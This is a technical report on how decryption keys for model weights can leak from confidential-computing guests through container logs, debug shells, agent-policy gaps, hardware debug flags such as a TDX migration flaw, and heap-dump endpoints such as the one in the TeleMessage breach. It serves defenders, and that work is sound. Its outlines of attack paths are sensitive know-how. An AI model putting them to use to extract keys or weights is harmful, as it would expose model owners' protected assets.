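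The line leaves the protected boundary when the container runtime on the host requests the container's output from the agent. The agent sends it through a virtual socket, a direct connection between guest and host. In Edgeless Systems' software for confidential containers, the agent checks each request from the host against an agent policy. However, the company's *Hardening* explains that the default policy lets the host read logs so that normal debugging works.

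According to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*, the container runtime then writes the line, like any other container output, to a file under /var/log/pods on the node. The kubelet (the Kubernetes agent on the node) reads that file when someone requests the log. By default, the kubelet starts a new file after 10 MiB and keeps five files per container, but it shows users only the newest. If a server logs 1 MiB a day, a key printed at start-up disappears from view after about ten days but stays on the disk for about fifty.

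Many clusters run a log collector on every node, which can read the log files of all the application containers there and forwards them to a central store. Kubernetes doesn't provide this store, so teams run one themselves or pay a vendor. If Kubernetes evicts a pod, it removes the pod's log files from the node, but the central store keeps its copy. Lightstep, a monitoring service, tells customers that they control what they send and should leave out sensitive data.

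| Stop | Inside the protected boundary? | Who can read the line |
|---|---|---|
| Program's standard output | Yes | The program, root in the guest |
| Guest agent | Yes | Root in the guest |
| Host's container runtime | No, this is the first stop outside | Host administrator, cloud operator |
| Log file on the node's disk | No | The same people, the log collector, anyone with permission to fetch pod logs |
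| Log collector | No | Whoever runs the collector |
| Central store or outside vendor | No | Staff who can search the logs, the vendor, an intruder at either |

### The Contrast leak

Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running Kubernetes pods in confidential VMs, leaked secrets this way in two series of releases. Its Coordinator checks each pod's attestation and issues that pod's secrets. A container called the initializer collects them before the application starts.

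Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery* describes how the Coordinator generates one random seed and derives a workload secret from it for each application. The initializer can use this secret to set up an encrypted disk. In Edgeless Systems' example, the initializer uses a key generated from the workload secret to encrypt the disk of Vault, a server that stores other programs' secrets. If a team kept model weights on such a disk, the workload secret would be as valuable as a data key.

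In version 1.8.0 and earlier, Contrast's initializer printed the workload secret when its log level was "info" (the default) or "debug". OSV's *Contrast workload secrets leak to logs on INFO level* (2025) reports that Kubernetes users with permission to fetch pod logs could then read the secret, as could anyone with access to the stored logs, most notably the cloud provider. The provider usually also supplies the disk, so it would have had both the ciphertext and the secret that unlocks it.

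The flaw's severity score is 7.3 out of 10 (high). An attacker with only low privileges could seriously compromise the data's confidentiality and integrity without any action by a user.

Deployments that didn't use workload secrets, either directly or for encrypted disks, were not at risk. This includes applications designed to keep data from their own operator, because they can't use workload secrets. As a workaround, users could set CONTRAST_LOG_LEVEL to "warn" for the initializer and rerun Contrast's configuration command, contrast generate. Rerunning it is probably necessary because Contrast's policy fixes the environment variables that a container may receive.

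Edgeless Systems fixed the flaw in version 1.8.1 in May 2025 but did not copy the fix to the main branch. Upgrading to version 1.9.0 therefore brought the leak back, and it remained until 1.12.2. The second advisory, in GitLab's *Contrast leaks workload secrets to logs on INFO level* (2025), is dated 28 August, three months after the first, and has the same severity score.

Attestation could not have caught either leak, since the initializer was approved software. Edgeless Systems knew the general danger. Its *Security Considerations* told application developers that the host could see container logs by default and that they must keep sensitive information out of them, but the company's own initializer broke that rule.

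Upgrading stops new leaks but leaves the old secret in use, because Contrast derives the same workload secret after an update or a recovery. According to Corgea's copy of the second advisory, users should therefore treat the secrets as compromised and set up Contrast from scratch. The first advisory had no instruction to replace anything, so anyone who followed only that one may still have a disk whose secret is in an old log archive.

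Neither advisory reports that anyone exploited the leak, but the Coordinator would have no record of somebody using a secret copied from a log.

### How secrets get into messages

The security company Miggo (2025) traced the Contrast leak to a statement that logged the whole response to a certificate request, including the workload secret. The patch replaced that statement with a generic message. Miggo generated this analysis with AI, so it deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the advisories.

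A developer who logs a whole response often just wants to know that the request worked. Even if the response contains no secrets at the time, a colleague may later add one. The existing log statement will then print it, and a reviewer who looks only at the colleague's change won't see any logging code.

The next three causes are familiar from ordinary software, but their application to weight keys is inferred from how the tools work. One is request tracing, in which a network library prints each request and response. During key release, this could expose the credential in the request and the data key in the response. If the protocol relies on TLS alone, the library can print the key because it handles the response after decryption. If the KMS has also encrypted the data key under the guest's short-lived public key, the trace shows the key only as ciphertext.

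Tracing is usually off by default, but people turn it on when something such as key release fails. Kubermatic, which sells Kubernetes management software, warns that logging at levels 4 and 5 sharply increases the amount of personal data in Kubernetes logs. Programs often read their log level from an environment variable, as the Contrast initializer does. Unless the agent policy restricts those variables, as Contrast's does, the host might turn on tracing itself and wait for the key to appear in the logs.

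In the 2022 talk abstract *Logging, debugging and error management in Confidential Computing*, Bursell recommended separate logging profiles for different stages of deployment, with close control over who uses them. Attestation can help enforce this. If the debug profile is part of the measured configuration, the model owner can leave its measurement off the approved list for the production key.

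Error messages can leak a key by quoting the input that caused the error. If someone pastes in a data key with a stray character at the end, a program that reports "invalid hexadecimal value" and prints the value has logged the real key plus one character. Tests with a correctly formatted key would never produce this message.

Traces can also contain secrets. A trace follows one request through several programs. Each program records its part, along with named values called attributes, such as the address it contacted. A developer might attach all the parameters of a key request as attributes to make failures easier to diagnose. Programs normally send traces over the network instead of printing them, so a policy that stops the host from reading standard output has no effect on them.

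### Stopping a secret before it is printed

The agent policy can deny the host all output, but in an early version of Contrast this could freeze the application. Edgeless Systems' *Security Considerations* for version 1.1 explained that the agent then stopped reading the pipe, which could fill up and block the program the next time it printed something. Developers who needed to hide output had to discard it inside the container. With both methods, the operator loses information needed to fix a failing service, so most teams will want a less drastic one.

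Programmers can store a key in a special type that prints a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" when a program logs it. Code that needs the real key must retrieve it with an explicit call, and reviewers can search the code for those calls. This takes little effort and would prevent many accidental leaks, including some in which a program prints a whole structure that contains the key.

The protection lasts only while the key stays in that type. An encryption library usually needs the raw bytes, and if it prints them in an error message, the wrapper doesn't hide them. A network response may also hold the secret as ordinary bytes because the program has not wrapped it yet. If the Contrast initializer logged such a response, a safe type later in the program would not have prevented the leak. Even a wrapped key can be printed in Go, the language of the initializer, because the standard formatter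 ignores a field's custom printing method if the field is private to its package.

Pattern-based redaction searches each finished log line for strings that look sensitive and replaces them. Kubermatic's sample patterns cover email addresses, IP addresses and passwords in web addresses, so they would miss a data key. An operator could add a pattern for 64 hexadecimal characters, but this would also remove the image hashes that engineers need when attestation fails.

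The filter would also miss the key in other forms. In Base64, a 32-byte key is 44 characters long. Go prints raw bytes as a list of decimal numbers by default, and some tools put a colon between each pair of hexadecimal digits. A program may also split the key across two lines. A filter could search for the actual key in all of these forms without removing harmless hashes, but it would need its own copy of the key and would have to run inside the guest.

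When logs are redacted matters as much as which patterns the redaction looks for. Kubermatic recommends cleaning logs before sharing them with its support staff, then checking the first 100 lines by hand. This can keep a key from the support engineer, but by then the key has already reached the host and the log collector. The manual check would also miss a key in an error message on line 5,000.

### Apple's and Meta's lists of permitted output

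Blocking all output except what has been approved is safer than searching for every possible secret. Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its customers' devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that collecting metrics and error logs not weaken the system's privacy protections. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as saying that the servers have no general-purpose logging mechanism. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a server, and several layers of review guard against mistakes.

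Apple announced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* that it was publishing the source code of splunkloggingd, the program that filters outgoing logs, so outside researchers can look for gaps in the filter. Apple designed the filter to protect its users' data, but the same kind of filter could stop a key that decrypts model weights from leaving in a log.

Even when a program logs only permitted fields, keys can leak through any field that accepts free text. For example, a text field called "error" could include a key that the program quotes from its input. A numeric field for "seconds taken to load the model" leaves little room for an accidental leak.

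Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025; third version, October 2026) describes the company's controls in more detail. Meta lets logs leave the confidential VM only through explicit channels and exports no operating-system logs. The filtering rules are part of the VM image, so attestation covers them, and changing them requires a code change and a review.

For ordinary text logs, each service in the guest sends its messages to rsyslog, a standard Linux logging program. rsyslog writes one unfiltered copy to a file that stays inside the guest and passes another to an export program, which sends out only messages that match an approved pattern. Each application's developers have to study its logs and choose patterns that help with troubleshooting and contain no user data. The patterns also have to be specific, because one that accepts "Could not load model:" followed by any text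 would let a key through.

Some of Meta's applications also produce structured logs, in which each entry has a fixed set of fields, such as a request number, an operation and an error type. The application filters each field before sending it. Developers already control the fields, so the filter is mainly meant to remove sensitive data from error traces.

Meta applies lighter controls to metrics. It exports an application's counters without filtering them inside the guest, reasoning that they contain only numbers and that the developers review them. For the operating system, it exports disk space, a few GPU readings, and total processor and memory use without a breakdown by program. It also limits how often outsiders can take readings.

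These controls protect much better against accidental leaks than against malicious code in the guest. Four 64-bit counters can hold an entire 32-byte key, and each would look like an ordinary number. Meta's threat model covers malicious changes that leak data through logs, and Meta also relies on multi-party review and restricted build systems to keep such code out.

Meta lets the guest export logs without restriction during a setup phase, which ends once the guest has generated its TLS key pair and linked it to the attestation report. The guest can't return to this phase later. The rule makes sense for private messages, because users send them only after checking the attestation. But if a system that protects weights fetched its data key and loaded the weights during a similar phase, its logs would be unfiltered when a leak would be most dangerous. Such a system has to start filtering logs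 before the first key release. Contrast's initializer, for example, leaked the workload secret during start-up, before the application ran.

### Encrypting logs to the model owner

A model owner who needs detailed logs could have the guest encrypt them before they leave it. The owner would put a public key in the measured configuration, and a logging program in the guest would encrypt each batch of messages so that only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The host, the collector and the vendor could still store and forward the logs but couldn't read them. The guest could also send its logs over an encrypted connection directly to a server that the owner runs. Kubernetes already supports running a log collector in the same pod as the application. In a confidential container, this would put the collector inside the guest.

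This would have made the Contrast leak far less serious. OSV lists the workload owner among those meant to have access to workload secrets, so the owner would have learned nothing new from a log that only they could read. But a long-lived secret would still have been left in an archive, and more of the owner's employees might be able to search that archive than use the key-management system.

Encryption covers only messages that reach the logging program. If the application prints an error before that program starts, or a library writes directly to standard output, the text can still reach the host unencrypted, so the agent policy must also block the normal log route. Encryption also means that the cloud operator cannot diagnose faults from the logs and has to ask the model owner for help. If users need protection from the model owner, their prompts must stay out of these logs too, because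 the owner can read them.

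## Who can open a shell, read output or switch on debugging in a protected machine?

An administrator with a root shell in the guest can read the data key or the decrypted weights directly from the inference server's memory, even if no program prints them. Kubernetes commands or a login service in the guest's operating system can provide the shell. A debug setting in the processor can open the guest's memory to the host without any login. Developers need these features while they build a system, so the model owner has to make sure that the features are off in production and that the KMS withholds the key if any are on.

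### Kubernetes commands and the agent policy

Cluster administrators routinely use four commands to look inside a container. The exec command starts a new program in it, usually a shell. The attach command connects to a program that is already running, cp copies files in or out, and logs shows what the container has printed. In a confidential container, all four depend on requests from the host to the Kata agent, and the agent policy can block those requests.

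| Command | Request to the agent | Effect of refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| exec | ExecProcessRequest | No new program starts |
| cp | ExecProcessRequest, because the command runs an archiving program in the container | The copy fails |
| logs | ReadStreamRequest, which the host sends to collect output as the program runs | The host's log file stays empty |
| attach | ReadStreamRequest for output, WriteStreamRequest for input | The administrator sees no output or cannot type |

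The host uses a request called CopyFileRequest to send files, such as mounted settings, into the guest. The request is unrelated to the cp command. Red Hat's *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments* notes that pods need it for basic functions when the host and guest have no shared file system. A policy therefore often has to allow the request and limit which files the host can write.

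The tool that generates policies for Kata did not restrict copy requests tightly enough. According to Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In github.com/kata-containers/kata-containers*, a host could use these requests to change a container's image inside the guest, and the flaw affected Confidential Containers workloads that relied on the generated policy. A host that replaced part of the inference server with its own code could probably obtain the key without using exec.

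At least one product has made its default policy stricter. OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, used to permit every request to a confidential container by default, and Red Hat warned that users could accidentally leave exec enabled in production. Since release 1.11 of Red Hat's confidential-container software, exec and logs fail by default. A developer who needs them can override the policy for a single pod through initdata.

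The change took several releases. Red Hat's *OSC 1.9.0* describes a build whose default policy refused exec. If a developer supplied initdata without a policy, the software failed to apply the default and the pod did not start, which was inconvenient but safe. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo*, written for release 1.10, still called the default "permissive" and recommended that users refuse exec, log reads and changes to the policy.

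Defaults differ between products, so an owner should write an explicit policy in initdata, where a strict verifier will reject any change.

### Consoles, remote login and debug images

The agent policy controls requests to the Kata agent, but the guest's operating system may offer other ways in. A hypervisor normally gives a virtual machine a serial console, a simple text terminal, and the host can read whatever the guest prints there. An administrator may also be able to open a shell if the guest has a login prompt on the console or runs an SSH server for remote login. Red Hat disables both kinds of login in the VMs that run its confidential containers.

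Developers still need to log in while they test an image, so some vendors provide a separate debug version. For example, Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes two images for Confidential Space, which runs a single container in a confidential VM. The production image has remote access disabled, while the debug image gives the operator root access over SSH. The debug VM also keeps running after the workload ends, so the operator can examine what it left behind. Google intends the debug image only for tests on non-production data.

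Both images are genuine Google software, so a VM running either one can obtain a signed attestation token, which describes the VM. The owner's release policy has to check the fields that distinguish the two images. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the same value, CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE, for both images in the swname field, which names the operating system, so a policy that checks only this field would accept the debug image.

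The dbgstat field distinguishes debug images from production images. Google Cloud's *证明断言* gives its value as "enable" for the debug image and "disabled-since-boot" for the production image. Only production images carry support labels, and Google Cloud recommends requiring the label STABLE. This excludes every debug image and, from April 2027, will also exclude production images older than about six months.

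Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, considered what could happen if an owner left this condition out. They did the assessment for NCC Group, a security consultancy hired by Google. In their scenario, the encrypted data and its keys are in Amazon's cloud, which grants access to workloads that present an acceptable token. If the access policy does not require the STABLE label, an operator can run the approved workload on a debug image, log in over SSH and steal the token, which can then give the operator access to the data.

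Pey and colleagues list no existing control against this threat. They found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation of Confidential Space, and they present the scenario as a possible misconfiguration, not an incident. They warn that readers of Google's documentation may not appreciate how much depends on the label.

### Debug settings in processors and GPUs

Hardware debug settings can give the host access even if the guest has no login service. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. All three include a debug setting because an ordinary debugger cannot read protected memory from outside. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have a developer-tools mode.

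| Technology | What the host gains when debugging is on | Where the evidence shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | It can read and change the enclave's memory with special instructions | A debug attribute beside the enclave's hash |
| Intel TDX | It can access the guest's private memory and processor state | The debug flag in a 64-bit attributes field |
| AMD SEV-SNP | It can ask AMD's security processor to decrypt guest memory | The debug bit in the guest policy |
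| NVIDIA CC-DevTools | It works with a GPU that has its security protections disabled | The GPU's mode in its attestation report |

The three processor technologies keep the debug setting in a separate field from the measurement. Turning on debugging doesn't change the guest's software, so the measurement stays the same and the verifier has to check both the measurement and the debug field. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google in collaboration with Intel, explains that a TDX guest with the debug flag on counts as untrusted.

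AMD's debugging setting is part of the guest policy, a short list of permissions for the whole VM. This policy is different from the agent policy in a confidential container. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* lists values that don't allow debugging or the use of a migration agent, which can help move the VM to another machine.

Meta also disallows debugging and migration in the confidential VMs that summarise WhatsApp messages. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), another NCC Group review, reports that AMD's firmware enforces these restrictions. The attestation report includes them, so a user's phone or another server can check them before sending any data.

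NVIDIA's H100 GPU has three modes. CC-Off provides no confidential computing protection. CC-On activates all the protections and disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use their readings to infer what a job is doing. NVIDIA says CC-DevTools follows the same workflow as CC-On, but disables the protections and enables the counters so that developers can find bottlenecks. A model owner should assume that the host can read weights on a GPU in this mode.

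The GPU's attestation report shows which mode the GPU is in, according to ACM Queue, but this helps only if somebody checks the report. In CC-On mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or a user marks the GPU as ready. In CC-DevTools mode, the driver marks the GPU as ready automatically, so a server can load weights onto a GPU that nobody has attested. NVIDIA tells users to attest the GPU before doing any work and says attestation fails in CC-DevTools mode.

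A team could end up in devtools mode by following an example. In the forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user noted that NVIDIA's deployment guide showed how to set the GPU to devtools and asked whether the full mode was available. It was, but anyone who had copied the guide's command would have left the protections off.

### Two guests that pass attestation and expose the key

Suppose a model owner approves an inference image and tells the KMS to release the data key to any TDX guest with that image's measurement. The host starts the approved image with the debug flag on. The evidence is genuine and shows both the matching measurement and the debug flag, but the release policy checks only the measurement, so the KMS releases the key. The host then reads the key from the guest's memory.

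The owner can prevent this by adding a condition that debugging must be off. The Confidential Space scenario has the same cause, but there the access comes from a debug image instead of a processor setting.

A more careful owner requires debugging to be off and the initdata to match an approved version. The agent policy in that initdata blocks exec and log reads, but it allows SetPolicyRequest, which the host can use to give the agent a new policy. The pod starts, passes attestation and receives the key. The host then sends a policy that allows exec, and uses exec to open a shell.

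In this second case, the measurement covers the policy the guest started with, not its replacement. A new attestation report would still contain the approved values while the shell was open. This example is an inference from how the requests work, but the sample policy in Red Hat's 2025 guide to debugging has this combination of rules. The owner needs to refuse SetPolicyRequest as well, as Red Hat recommends in the documentation change for release 1.10.

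Contrast makes the policy part of each workload's identity. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explains that only pods with a registered policy receive the certificates they need to join the deployment. If a host starts a pod with a more permissive policy, the pod therefore won't get a certificate. The registered policy must still prevent the host from replacing it later.

### The TDX migration flaw

Checking the debug flag before releasing a key also fails if the host can turn the flag on afterwards. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw, CVE-2025-30513, that lets the host do this in TDX guests that allow live migration. Cloud operators use live migration to move running VMs to another machine, with only a brief pause, so they can repair or update the original one.

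During a migration, the TDX module, the Intel software that enforces TDX's protections, imports the guest's settings on the destination machine and rejects the guest if they allow debugging. However, the destination host could interrupt the import and turn on the debug flag with a function meant for setting up new guests. The module did not check the flag again when the import resumed.

The host then had complete access to the guest's private memory. If the guest was an inference server, this memory could include the data key and the decrypted weights. The verifier would have released the key before the migration, when debugging was still off. The guest takes no active part in a migration, so it could not have raised an alarm.

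An attacker needed to control only one machine, because the same host could act as both source and destination. Google's researchers demonstrated this on a TDX machine, where they turned on the debug flag and then read the key that protects a guest's data during migration.

Intel (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, scoring it 7.9 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system and 8.4 under version 4.0. It affects TDX module versions up to 1.5.20 or 2.0.12, depending on the processor. Swidowski and colleagues report that versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 fix it. They found no evidence of exploitation among Google's confidential VM customers, but that finding doesn't cover other clouds.

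Google's researchers advise customers to use the attestation report to check that migration is off until the fix is fully deployed. After that, customers who allow migration should require a minimum version of the TDX module on both the source and the destination. Otherwise, an operator could move a guest from a patched machine to a vulnerable one.

An inference server usually doesn't need live migration. The operator can start a second guest on another machine, wait for it to pass attestation and load the weights, and then redirect requests to it. This takes longer and needs spare GPUs, but the KMS checks the new machine before any key reaches it.

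### Debugging a fault that occurs only in production

These restrictions make debugging harder for operators. Red Hat says some faults appear only in production, where the workload's owner may need to inspect a live pod with real data. But allowing this access risks exposing the data to the administrators whom confidential computing is supposed to exclude.

Developers can reproduce the fault in a replica. Red Hat suggests starting a new confidential pod with a policy that lets the developer read logs but blocks exec. It also mentions running the workload in a pod without confidential computing, but warns that this is rarely suitable for production.

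The replica can use dummy weights, such as random numbers arranged in the same files and layers as the real ones. It also needs its own data key and a separate release policy. The approved list for the production key must exclude the replica's looser configuration, or the host could start the replica and request the real weights. A careless log line or an open shell in the replica then exposes only the dummy weights and their key.

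Developers can investigate most failures in attestation, key release, file loading and memory use with dummy weights. Dummy weights won't reproduce a fault that depends on the real weights, such as a calculation that overflows after a particular prompt. The replica may also need different hardware settings. NVIDIA doesn't support its Nsight profiling tools in Protected PCIe mode, which covers several GPUs attached to one VM, so a developer can't profile that configuration exactly as it runs in production.

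If the fault won't recur in a replica, the owner can open a channel that only they can use. Red Hat describes a helper container that sends redacted logs to an outside server, and another that runs an SSH server. The developer builds an SSH public key into the second helper's image, so only somebody with the matching private key can log in. The cluster administrator relays the encrypted traffic but can't open a session.

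The SSH helper gives a developer most of the tools they would have on an ordinary server. In the example manifest, the helper and the application can see each other's processes and the developer logs in as root, so the developer can usually read the application's environment and memory. A thief who copied the SSH private key from the developer's laptop could do the same without passing attestation, which makes that key almost as sensitive as the data key.

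Red Hat's command for adding the helper creates a copy of the failing pod, so the developer gets a new process that may not show the fault. The developer can include the helper in the original pod instead, but then a login service runs in production all the time.

Red Hat's example is also unsafe to use as published. The guide includes the private key for its sample SSH image, and the sample policy allows that image. Anyone who has read the guide and can reach the SSH port could therefore log in to a pod that uses the sample image and policy unchanged.

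The sample manifest's second weakness is that its encoded policy differs from the readable one in the guide. The readable policy blocks the host from copying in a file if its path contains any of three SSH-related terms, but the encoded policy blocks it only if the path contains all three. The encoded policy therefore probably doesn't stop the host from replacing the list of accepted SSH keys. An owner should decode and review the policy in the manifest, because the guest will enforce that one.

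Some faults are in the guest's operating system and may not be visible from a helper container. For these, Red Hat suggests a debug VM image with an SSH server that accepts only the owner's key. In release 1.8 and earlier, the setting that selects the image applied to the whole cluster, so every new confidential pod would use the debug image until an administrator restored the normal one. Since release 1.9, a developer can select the debug image for a single pod.

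If the debug image has to load real weights, the owner must approve its measurement for the production key, and that approval should expire quickly. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta's system originally accepted proof of approval for old VM images indefinitely, so an attacker could have kept using an image with known vulnerabilities. Meta fixed this by adding a timestamp that the software checks. An old debug image whose login key had leaked would be even more useful to an attacker.

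The strictest option is to allow no interactive access to production, even for the owner. For a production Confidential Space VM, Google Cloud suggests diagnosing a failure from the workload's return code and its output, which the developer can redirect to Google's logging service. That output needs the same precautions as other logs. If it doesn't explain the failure, the developer has to add a new log message, release a new image and wait for the fault to happen again.

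Data can leave the guest even without a shell. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the hypervisor could have attached extra network interfaces to Meta's VMs, which could have let private data out. Meta fixed this before the review ended. The inference server may also have its own diagnostic endpoints, which the agent policy and the hardware debug settings do not control.

No interactive access is still the best default for a guest that holds valuable weights. An inference server rarely contains anything that a developer needs to recover, so the operator can usually restart it and investigate the fault in a replica. If the fault occurs only with the real weights, the owner can briefly run a debug image on a machine they control, where an open shell doesn't expose the weights to the cloud operator. If the fault also depends on the cloud operator's hardware, the owner may have to accept the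 risk of running a temporary debug image in the cloud.

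## Can a profiler or diagnostic endpoint read a key from a running server?

Many servers include diagnostic tools that help developers find slow code and memory problems. Some of these tools answer requests over the network, so they can send data out of a guest that has no shell, login service or debug flag. Most profilers report only which functions are running and for how long, but a heap-dump endpoint returns a copy of the memory where the program keeps its data, which can include a data key.

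### Profilers, process inspectors and heap dumps

A sampling profiler interrupts a program many times a second and records which function is running. pprof, the profiler for the Go programming language, can publish its results on web pages. Its heap profile lists where the program allocated memory and how much, but not what that memory contains. Another page shows the program's full command line, so a key passed as a command-line argument would appear there. pprof can also print each running function's arguments as hexadecimal numbers. For a key, these are usually the address and length of a buffer, not its contents.

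The security company Cure53 (2020) found these pages open in Node Exporter, a program that reports a machine's performance, and rated the problem low severity. That rating seems right for the risk to secrets, but the pages can also help an attacker crash a server. Aqua Security's *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* describes tests in which repeated profiling requests crashed a Kubernetes pod and cut off a cloud machine until somebody rebooted it. A crash can also leave a memory dump.

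Python's tools can reveal more. py-spy, a widely used profiler, runs as a separate process and reads the Python program's memory to find which function is running. It normally prints function names and line numbers, but one option adds the values of local variables. If a developer used that option while the server was decrypting weights, a key stored as text could appear in the output. Since version 3.14, Python also lets one process make another run a script, and that script can read any variable in the process running it.

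Both tools need Linux's permission for process tracing, the method debuggers use to inspect a running program. A process that may trace another can read all of the other process's memory. Memory encryption stops the host from tracing processes inside the guest, so the danger comes from an attacker who already runs code in the guest, or from a web page in the guest that starts a tracing tool on request.

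Heap dumps are the most serious case. Spring Boot, a popular framework for Java web services, has a monitoring add-on called Actuator. One of its endpoints (web addresses that perform a particular function) returns the program's heap as a binary file, according to Spring's *Heap Dump (heapdump)*. The Java heap holds the program's objects, including text and byte arrays, so the file would include a data key the program was using. The file leaves out memory that other libraries allocate outside the heap, where large weight files are often loaded.

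A simple text search can find a key stored as hexadecimal text. A key stored as 32 raw bytes looks like any other binary data, but an attacker who also has the encrypted weights can test possible keys against the weights. A 150-megabyte dump contains about 150 million possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try.

### The TeleMessage breach

The best-documented theft through a heap-dump endpoint was from TeleMessage in May 2025. The company made modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps that copied every message to an archive server. It had just become widely known after a news photograph showed the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, using its version of Signal.

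*How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (Lee, 2025) describes the attack on TeleMessage as the hacker explained it to the journalist Micah Lee. The hacker scanned TeleMessage's sites for pages that anyone could open and found an address on the archive server that returned a heap dump of about 150 MB without requiring a password. The whole attack took 15 to 20 minutes.

On 4 May a hacker loaded the address repeatedly, getting a new dump each time. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked data, later gave journalists and researchers 2,729 of these files, about 410 GB in total. Lee (2025), in *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more*, extracted 60,012 messages from the files, 36,388 of them in plaintext. The message counts are rough because he skipped incomplete records and some messages appear more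 than once.

Lee (2025) reports in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access plaintext chat logs* that the dumps also contained usernames and plaintext passwords, which the hacker used to log in to the archive site. This gave the hacker a list of what appeared to be 747 employees of US Customs and Border Protection. Lee also found private keys in the dumps but had not worked out what they were for.

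TeleMessage suspended its service after a second hacker broke in. NVD's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, confirms that attackers exploited it in May 2025. According to h0wdy's *Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927* (2025), CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 July.

A single dump shows memory at one moment, so a program gets some protection by keeping its key in memory only briefly. Repeated requests remove most of that protection. Suppose a server holds its key in readable form for only 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker takes 2,729 dumps at independent moments. The chance that at least one contains the key is:

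1 − 0.999^2,729 ≈ 93%

Some of the archived messages were still encrypted when they reached TeleMessage's server, and the dumps contained only their ciphertext, although names and phone numbers were readable. A program that downloads encrypted weights and passes them on can be protected in the same way if it never receives the data key. The inference server can't, because it has to decrypt the weights or receive them already decrypted.

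Attackers have stolen passwords and private keys through a heap-dump endpoint, but it is an inference that they could steal a weight key the same way. TeleMessage's server held messages, not model weights, and nothing in the reports suggests that it ran in a TEE.

### Defaults and internet-wide counts

Old default settings partly explain why heap dumps are exposed. Wiz's *Under the Radar* says that Actuator's heap-dump endpoint was open to anyone by default in releases up to version 1.5 (2017). Spring's documentation for version 1.5, however, says that access required a special administrator role by default, though developers could remove this check with one setting. Later versions publish only basic health and information pages by default. Wiz says developers often open other endpoints for testing and forget to close them before release.

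Spring has since made this mistake harder to make. In version 3.5, a developer has to change two settings instead of one to make heap dumps available, according to a Korean version of the release notes published by luvstudy. But Spring's *Default security filter chain has no authorization rule with Actuator* (2026) describes a critical flaw in versions 4.0.0 to 4.0.5 that let unauthorised users reach every endpoint in certain applications. If a developer had enabled heap dumps and relied on Spring's default login check, this flaw could have exposed the dumps.

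The largest count comes from Aqua Security, which used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It found about 296,000 exporters (programs like Node Exporter) and 40,000 servers running Prometheus, the monitoring system that collects their data (The Hacker News, 2024). Most Prometheus components include pprof by default, but Aqua did not check whether each one had an open pprof page. The 336,000 machines it counted are therefore likely to expose profiling data, but few of their pprof pages would return a key. Aqua did find passwords and API keys in the ordinary monitoring data that some of the servers published.

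There is no comparable count of open heap dumps. Wiz, also using Shodan, reports around 92,000 endpoints running Actuator, and says that 2.3 percent of the exposed instances in its cloud data allowed anyone to download a heap dump. These figures come from different sets of servers, so multiplying them to get about 2,100 would not give a reliable count. In July 2025 h0wdy found 334 internet addresses running Actuator through Shodan and a similar service, Censys, but did not test whether they served heap dumps. The gap between 92,000 and 334 probably reflects different search methods, so neither is a reliable basis for an estimate.

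Attackers look for these endpoints. By 16 July 2025 GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet scanning, had seen 11 addresses trying to exploit the TeleMessage flaw and 2,009 scanning for Actuator over 90 days. GitLab's *Zipkin Server vulnerable to Insecure Resource Initialization through its /heapdump endpoint* also lists the same weakness in Zipkin, a server that collects request traces, through version 3.5.1.

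### Diagnostic options in model servers

The main open-source inference servers are written mostly in Python and C++, so they don't have Actuator's heap-dump endpoint. Their own diagnostic options usually reveal timings or users' prompts. The table covers vLLM and SGLang, two servers for language models; Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server; and Ray, which spreads Python programs across several machines and often runs beneath a model server. It describes releases from 2025, and defaults change between versions, so a model owner should test the exact image before approving it.

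| Software | Diagnostic option and default | What it can reveal | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Profiler, off unless the operator enables it at launch | Names, timings and sometimes sizes of calculations | The optional API key covers only addresses under /v1, which excludes the profiler |
| SGLang | Profiler, available on request; request dumping, off until a request enables it | Timings; users' prompts and the model's answers | None unless the operator sets an API key |
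| Triton | Tracing, off by default | Timings or, at the most detailed level, complete inputs and outputs | None by default; the operator can require a secret header |
| Ray | Dashboard, on by default but reachable only from the same machine | Function names, memory use and logs | Optional token from version 2.52; none in earlier versions |

None of these profilers is designed to return the contents of memory, so a data key is unlikely to appear in their output. However, SGLang's 2025 releases have an endpoint that returns the weights in a named part of the model, so that developers can check whether an update loaded correctly. The server returns only some of the values by default, but the requester can raise the limit. An attacker who could reach this endpoint might copy weights without needing the key.

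vLLM has a development mode, off by default, that adds requests for viewing the server's settings and calling its internal functions. Ray's dashboard also accepts new jobs, so anyone who can reach it without a token can run code on the machines and then look for the key directly. Teams often make the dashboard reachable from other machines because it is hard to use otherwise.

### Why attestation does not help

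Like a stray logging line, a heap-dump endpoint is part of the approved software, so a guest that contains one still passes attestation. Memory encryption doesn't prevent the leak either, because the processor decrypts the server's memory when the server reads it, and the server then sends the dump over the network. If the connection uses TLS, others can't read the dump in transit, but the person who requested it still can.

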